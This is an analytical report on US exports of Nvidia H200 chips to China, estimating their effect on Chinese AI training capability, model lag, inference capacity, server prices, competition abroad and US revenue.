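CNAS made a broader claim in January 2026, that about 890,000 H200-equivalents would be enough "to train models matching or exceeding current American frontier models". This is almost certainly right about computing power. Even the 75,000 chips one buyer could get would perform, in 90 days, three and a half times the estimated operations used to train GPT-5. But the comparison was with American models available in January 2026, and Chinese companies would have needed time to install the chips and train on them while American companies improved their own models. Chinese companies would also have needed comparable data and methods, which chip exports do not supply.

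Grunewald estimated that his forecast, equivalent to 320,000 B300s, would allow six training runs the size of Grok 4, while the table gives five. But he expected most of the chips to be H200s, and his conversion to B300s counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which a 16-bit run does not use. Counting the H200s and other chips directly gives about seven runs, so six is reasonable if none of the chips are used to serve users.

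The mix of chips China actually got is less suitable for training because most of the computing power came from Huawei, which planned to build about half of its chips only for processing users' input. Even if one company had all the H200s that probably reached the mainland, it could not complete one Grok 4 training run with them in 90 days.

### Does China already have enough?

Jensen Huang argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026 that China already has enough computing power to build leading models. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that China makes at least 60% of the world's "mainstream chips". He argued that China could simply connect more chips because AI is a parallel computing problem and energy in China is free.

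ChinaTalk replied that the 60% probably refers to the older kinds of chips found in cars and washing machines. It calculated that matching 100,000 Blackwells would take two billion such chips. Using the B200's correct 8-bit speed lowers that to just under a billion, which is still unrealistic. By ChinaTalk's count, China makes roughly a million chips a year that matter for AI, and the networking limits described earlier make it hard to connect more of them. To make up for weaker chips, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American laboratory does, even though they compete fiercely with one another.

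Huang has a point about China's total supply of chips, which is enough for several training runs as large as the largest publicly known one. Beijing could try to direct more of those chips to a single company. That company could train one very large model, but its competitors would have fewer chips for running experiments and serving users. If American training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the company would also need several times as many chips for its next model to keep up.

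### How much capability comes from computing power

The best statistical evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, along with estimates of each model's training operations. They then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

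*log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(operations) + period + developer + remainder*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The period term captures methods that spread across the industry, and the developer term captures each company's advantages. By this equation, a model that scores 70% would score about 75% if its developer had used twice as many operations, and 84% with ten times as many. Among the larger models from major developers, the coefficient is 0.47, so a tenfold increase would raise a 70% score to just 79%.

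Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They base this estimate mainly on comparing the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Shared improvements in methods over the same years had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in training compute. But training compute explains much less of the difference between models in general, accounting for 32% across all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. Models from a single company can differ fortyfold in how efficiently they turn training compute into test scores.

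The study leaves out reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and this is a serious omission for China. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques cut the computing power needed in initial training to reach a given performance roughly tenfold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored about the same as Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index, although xAI used about 88 times as many operations to train Grok 3.

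Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates for several large American models, but scaling remained the dominant factor at the frontier when they excluded those models.

Efficiency gains can also substitute for imports. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that changes to the model's design and training raised its scaling efficiency to about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. For training, that is like having 2.5 times as many chips, although American companies can copy such methods once Moonshot publishes them. Finding these methods also takes computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that some people blame Grok 4's modest results on a lack of the algorithmic improvements that other laboratories run many experiments to find.

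### Copying and learning from stronger models

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power might still keep up.

A laboratory with less computing power could invent better methods, but laboratories with more computing power also have good researchers and can run more experiments. It could also copy methods, as several companies did within months of the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. But the leaders can copy its methods too, and they will keep improving during a new training run, which may take another three months.

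Distillation, which means training a model on answers collected from a stronger one, gives more help to laboratories with less computing power. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the smallest of the R1-trained models scored only 34% on a difficult science test, compared with R1's 72%. Laboratories also still need their own trial-and-error training to develop reasoning across many tasks. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but does not eliminate it.

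The capability of Chinese models depends partly on access to American models, which chip exports do not affect. If American companies blocked suspicious accounts or kept their best models private, Chinese laboratories would need more computing power to stay as close to them in capability.

### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 differ on how large the gap is and whether it is growing or shrinking.

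CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

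The size of the gap varied by subject. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a private test of converting programs from one language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which makes its result more convincing, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, but The Decoder cites an independent index on which it stayed roughly constant.

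The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, but it didn't separate them by country. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

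Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Even a small percentage gap can represent several months of progress, because scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for all the leading models. All these evaluations cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that companies keep for themselves.

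### Months of progress per chip

None of these forecasts, evaluations or studies estimates how many months of progress China would gain per chip exported. A crude calculation shows what such an estimate would involve. The 890,000 H200s under the volume cap would have increased the computing power inside China by about 49%. If training runs grow in proportion to the total, and leading runs grow fivefold a year, the gain is worth

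*12 × log(1.49) ÷ log(5) ≈ 3 months*

The gain would be just under two months if better methods also tripled the value of each operation every year, because the frontier would then move faster. Without that adjustment, it would be about five months if companies used every H200 for training and had been using half of their existing chips for it. All three figures describe a one-time gain, which would not grow unless exports continued.

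For the 30,000 to 120,000 H200s that probably reached the mainland, the same assumptions give a change in the lag of two days to about a month. Benchmarks could not detect a change that small, because the American and British estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ by one to four months.

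## From computing power to economic effects

Chips that run finished models have economic value even if they are never used to train new models. Advocates and opponents of exports have claimed that H200s would let Chinese companies serve hundreds of millions more users, help them win customers abroad, and bring money to Nvidia and the US government. Company accounts show part of the revenue, but claims about the other effects are based mostly on estimates or arguments.

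### How many users 100,000 H200s could serve

IAPS calculated that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. It based this on the number of tokens a chip can process. The basic arithmetic is

*users = chips × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per user per day*

The number of tokens each chip can process varies between tests. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, each chip processed 982 tokens per second, counting both input and output, while every user received 50 tokens per second. At that rate, one chip would process 85 million tokens a day, and 100,000 chips would process 8.5 trillion. That is 10,600 tokens a day for each of 800 million people, slightly more than one exchange of the size SemiAnalysis tested (8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out).

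DeepSeek's own figures are about five times as high. The computing provider Atlas Cloud cites them for one day in February 2025, when an average of 1,814 H800s handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. Users received replies at only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which let each chip serve more people at once, and the system reused stored results for 56% of the input. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) supports the higher rate. Its 96 H100s would produce about 1,100 output tokens per chip per second on DeepSeek's mix of input and output, almost the same as DeepSeek reported.

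The table applies both rates to 100,000 H200s running around the clock.

| Use | Tokens per user per day | Users at SemiAnalysis's rate | Users at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short exchange | 9,000 | 940 million | 4.8 billion |
| Ten short exchanges | 90,000 | 94 million | 480 million |
| Office agent | 670,000 | 13 million | 64 million |
| Average Meta employee | 24 million | 360,000 | 1.8 million |

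The office agent is Alibaba's QwenWork. According to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026), 100,000 monthly memberships were equivalent to about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month.

The estimate of 800 million users is reasonable if people ask a chatbot a few short questions a day, but far too high if they use agents. Long reasoning also reduces the number of users the chips can serve. At DeepSeek's rate, 800 million users could each receive about 11,600 output tokens a day, enough for eleven short answers or one answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Faster replies reduce the number too. When SemiAnalysis doubled the speed to 100 tokens per second, each chip's total output fell to a quarter of its previous level.

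Agents often work with very long inputs, which slow the chips further. Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, a 40-fold drop. But agents reread much of the same material, so reusing stored results can recover part of the lost speed.

National figures show that casual users account for little of the demand. China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, fewer than IAPS's 800 million. But China used 500 trillion tokens a day that month, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), and 100,000 H200s could process only 2% to 9% of them. Businesses and agents presumably account for most of the rest, though smaller models probably process many of those tokens.

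The 500 trillion figure is uncertain. The official count was 140 trillion in March, and Zhang (2026) noted in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* that no independent data was available to verify that count. Growth of more than three and a half times in three months is possible, but the two figures may not count the same things.

### What the price of a server shows

Prices are better evidence of scarcity than user counts because they reflect what buyers are willing to pay. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier.

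*H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026), by the price data company SMM, shows a similar rise, from 2.1–2.2 million yuan at the low point in late 2025 to 4.8–5 million in the second quarter and almost 5.8 million in mid-September. An October 2025 filing that Reuters found also fits, giving a price of about 307 million yuan for 128 servers, or 2.4 million each.

Nvidia was expected to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, without the rest of the server. SMM's *Kunlunxin R200 Quoted at 2,650 Yuan, Domestic Inference Hits Low Price Range* put the extra cost of a complete H20 server at 650,000 to 1 million yuan. If the extra cost is similar for an H200 server, the complete server would cost 2.2 to 2.5 million yuan at Nvidia's price. A buyer who pays 6 million yuan is paying about $70,000 extra per chip, so one more chip is worth nearly $100,000 to that buyer, compared with Nvidia's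 price of $27,000.

A recorded purchase suggests a lower value. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university procurement result from October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each, which is still more than twice Nvidia's price.

SMM reported a five-year lease of H200 servers for 128,000 yuan per server per month. At that rent, the owner of a 6 million yuan server would need almost four years to recover the purchase price, before electricity costs. The rent is about $3.30 per chip per hour, less than the $4.00 median that IFP found for H200s at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies valued the use of the chips at three times the normal price, rents should have been much higher. Part of the purchase price may therefore reflect the security of owning a chip, or an expectation that chips will become even harder to get.

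A company that sells tokens could earn much more. If DeepSeek had sold each of its H800s' 2025 mix of tokens at the off-peak prices it charged for its V4 Pro model from August 2026, each chip would have brought in about 1,900 yuan a day, enough to cover an eighth of the price of a 6 million yuan server in 13 months. But V4 Pro is a different model and may need more computing power, and the calculation assumes that customers pay for every token.

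### Why unofficial prices mislead

The market for these servers is thin. In September, SMM found that most sellers wanted to sell at least 32 at a time, while about 60% of inquiries were for fewer than ten. One seller required customers who bought two servers to commit to another 16 or 32 for later delivery. Used servers cost only 6.3% less than new ones, a sign of real scarcity, but SMM also warned of false quotes.

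Prices can rise because smuggling gets harder, even if demand does not change. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that the price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million to 7 million yuan between late 2025 and April 2026, after an American prosecution disrupted the grey market. The same server cost $550,000 in the United States. Expectations also affect prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* reports that sellers in China cut H100 server prices in 2024 from over 3 million yuan to 2.7–2.8 million because the H200 was about to arrive.

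Most importantly, a price reflects the value of one more chip, not several hundred thousand. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the premium would shrink and might disappear, so multiplying the current premium by 600,000 would greatly overstate the shipment's value.

The price of AI services is a second sign of scarcity. In August, DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4 Pro output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens and set the off-peak price at half that, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*. Charging more in busy hours makes sense when chips are short, because it encourages customers to shift their use to quieter times. OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting some of their prices around the same time. But Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* points out that DeepSeek's earlier price began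 as a temporary promotion, so part of the increase may be a return to normal pricing.

### Chips, money or demand?

American cloud companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts the American companies' recent spending on data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. Tencent's total capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 31.9 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion), according to Machine Herald (2026). ByteDance's planned budget for Nvidia chips is 100 billion yuan for the whole year, which is less than two weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October rate.

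Chip supply seems to limit the largest Chinese companies more than money does. Tencent spent 63% more in the first quarter than in the previous one, and said its spending would rise sharply in the second half of the year as Chinese-designed chips became available. Alibaba's chief executive said that none of the company's cards in service were idle. Orders worth more than $35 billion for Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 also suggest that buyers have the money, even if they ordered more than they needed.

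Smaller companies are short of computing power and cash. According to ChinaTalk, insiders told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had postponed training a model to generate images and other media because it lacked both. Some companies that could no longer afford to buy a B300 server looked for one to rent instead.

Demand does not appear to be the limit, at least for good chips. Chinese officials put the country's AI computing power at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). They also reported that computing facilities nationwide were 71.4% in use. Some of the idle capacity may be weaker chips, or chips in places or systems that AI companies cannot easily use.

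McGuire argued in his CFR analysis that Chinese demand would outgrow domestic production and worsen the shortage. The official figures fit his argument. Daily token use was 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and reportedly 500 trillion in June, while official computing power grew by only 37%. The gap is too wide to attribute to a shortage alone, since more efficient software, smaller models and changes in counting could all explain part of it.

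### Competition for customers abroad

IAPS claimed that large exports would help Chinese AI companies take market share from American products worldwide. They could do this most directly by putting H200s in their own data centres abroad, but the January 2026 rule mostly blocks that, as McGuire notes in a CFR analysis.

A Chinese company can also serve foreign customers over the internet from data centres in China, though distance adds some delay and many foreign companies would not want to send their data there. Or it can use H200s for its Chinese users and move foreign customers onto chips it already has abroad. The rule does not prevent either, so it restricts Chinese cloud companies more than it restricts Chinese sales of AI services.

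American restrictions on rented chips limit the second option. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that Nvidia also asked its data-centre partners to get at least 51% of their cloud revenue from customers outside China.

Chinese models had already gained many foreign users without large imports of H200s. Morgan Stanley estimated that these models' share of global token use rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, according to The Standard. The article calls this nearly a tripling, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. Xinhua reported that Chinese models had led American ones for 13 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and a large share of tokens does not mean a large share of revenue, because Chinese models are often cheap. Anyone can run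 the open models, so an American cloud company may earn the money when a customer uses one.

More chips would probably help Chinese companies mainly by letting them keep prices low. Even after raising its prices, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro at peak hours, compared with $30 for OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. But OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.20, slightly less than DeepSeek's cheap model at peak hours. If a chip shortage keeps DeepSeek's prices up, it protects some sales for American companies.

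### What the United States earns

Sales of 890,000 H200s, CNAS's estimate of the volume cap, would bring Nvidia about $24 billion, equal to only about three weeks of its data-centre revenue at the October rate.

Not all of Nvidia's revenue from selling H200s to China would be additional. Selling chips already in stock would bring in money that Nvidia might not otherwise get, but a newly made H200 uses memory that could go into three-quarters of a B200. At IFP's average Blackwell price of $45,800, three-quarters of a B200 is worth about $34,000, more than the $27,000 Nvidia asks for an H200. While memory is the bottleneck, making new H200s for China would therefore reduce Nvidia's revenue in the short run. The company may still want the sales to keep Chinese developers on its software.

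IAPS estimates that the US government would collect at most $6.75 billion from the 25% charge, equal to 0.13% of federal tax revenue in 2025. The actual amount for 2026 is hard to infer from Nvidia's sales because the charge is a tariff, due when the chips enter the United States for testing. Sales were at most $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October, which would yield about $0.8 billion. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong went through the United States and customs valued them at $27,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $4 billion, whether or not China accepted them.

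### Output and productivity

None of the export forecasts estimates how much a given number of chips would add to Chinese output or productivity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That figure measures spending on things such as data centres, not what people achieve with AI. It is also a poor guide to the effect of selling chips to China, because GDP calculations subtract imports. A Chinese company's purchase of an H200 adds to both investment and imports, so it adds little to Chinese output until the company uses the chip.

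If 100,000 H200s each earned the 1,900 yuan a day calculated above, their direct effect would be roughly 70 billion yuan in revenue a year, or 0.05% of China's economy of about 140 trillion yuan. Actual revenue would probably be lower, since many users pay nothing. The estimate also leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. That gain could be much larger, and it is what matters for productivity.

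The Chinese evidence on those gains is mostly anecdotal. An official told Xinhua that AI inspection systems were more than six times as efficient as human inspectors, and that industrial AI models had cut the preclinical research time for some new drugs by 40%. According to Global Times, an AI agent cut response times on a public service hotline in north-eastern China by 30%. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI in some form. These figures do not show what would have happened without AI, and a system that detects scratches on a factory line may not need an H200.

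A useful study would need records of output, working hours and AI use from many companies, and a change in their access to computing power that was unrelated to their own prospects. Otherwise, successful companies that buy more AI would make it look as if the AI had caused their success. DeepSeek's price increase might provide such a change. Researchers could compare companies that relied on DeepSeek with similar ones that used other models, and see whether the first group cut its use of AI and produced less as a result. To estimate the effect per chip, they would also need to know how much a given number of H200s would have lowered the price.
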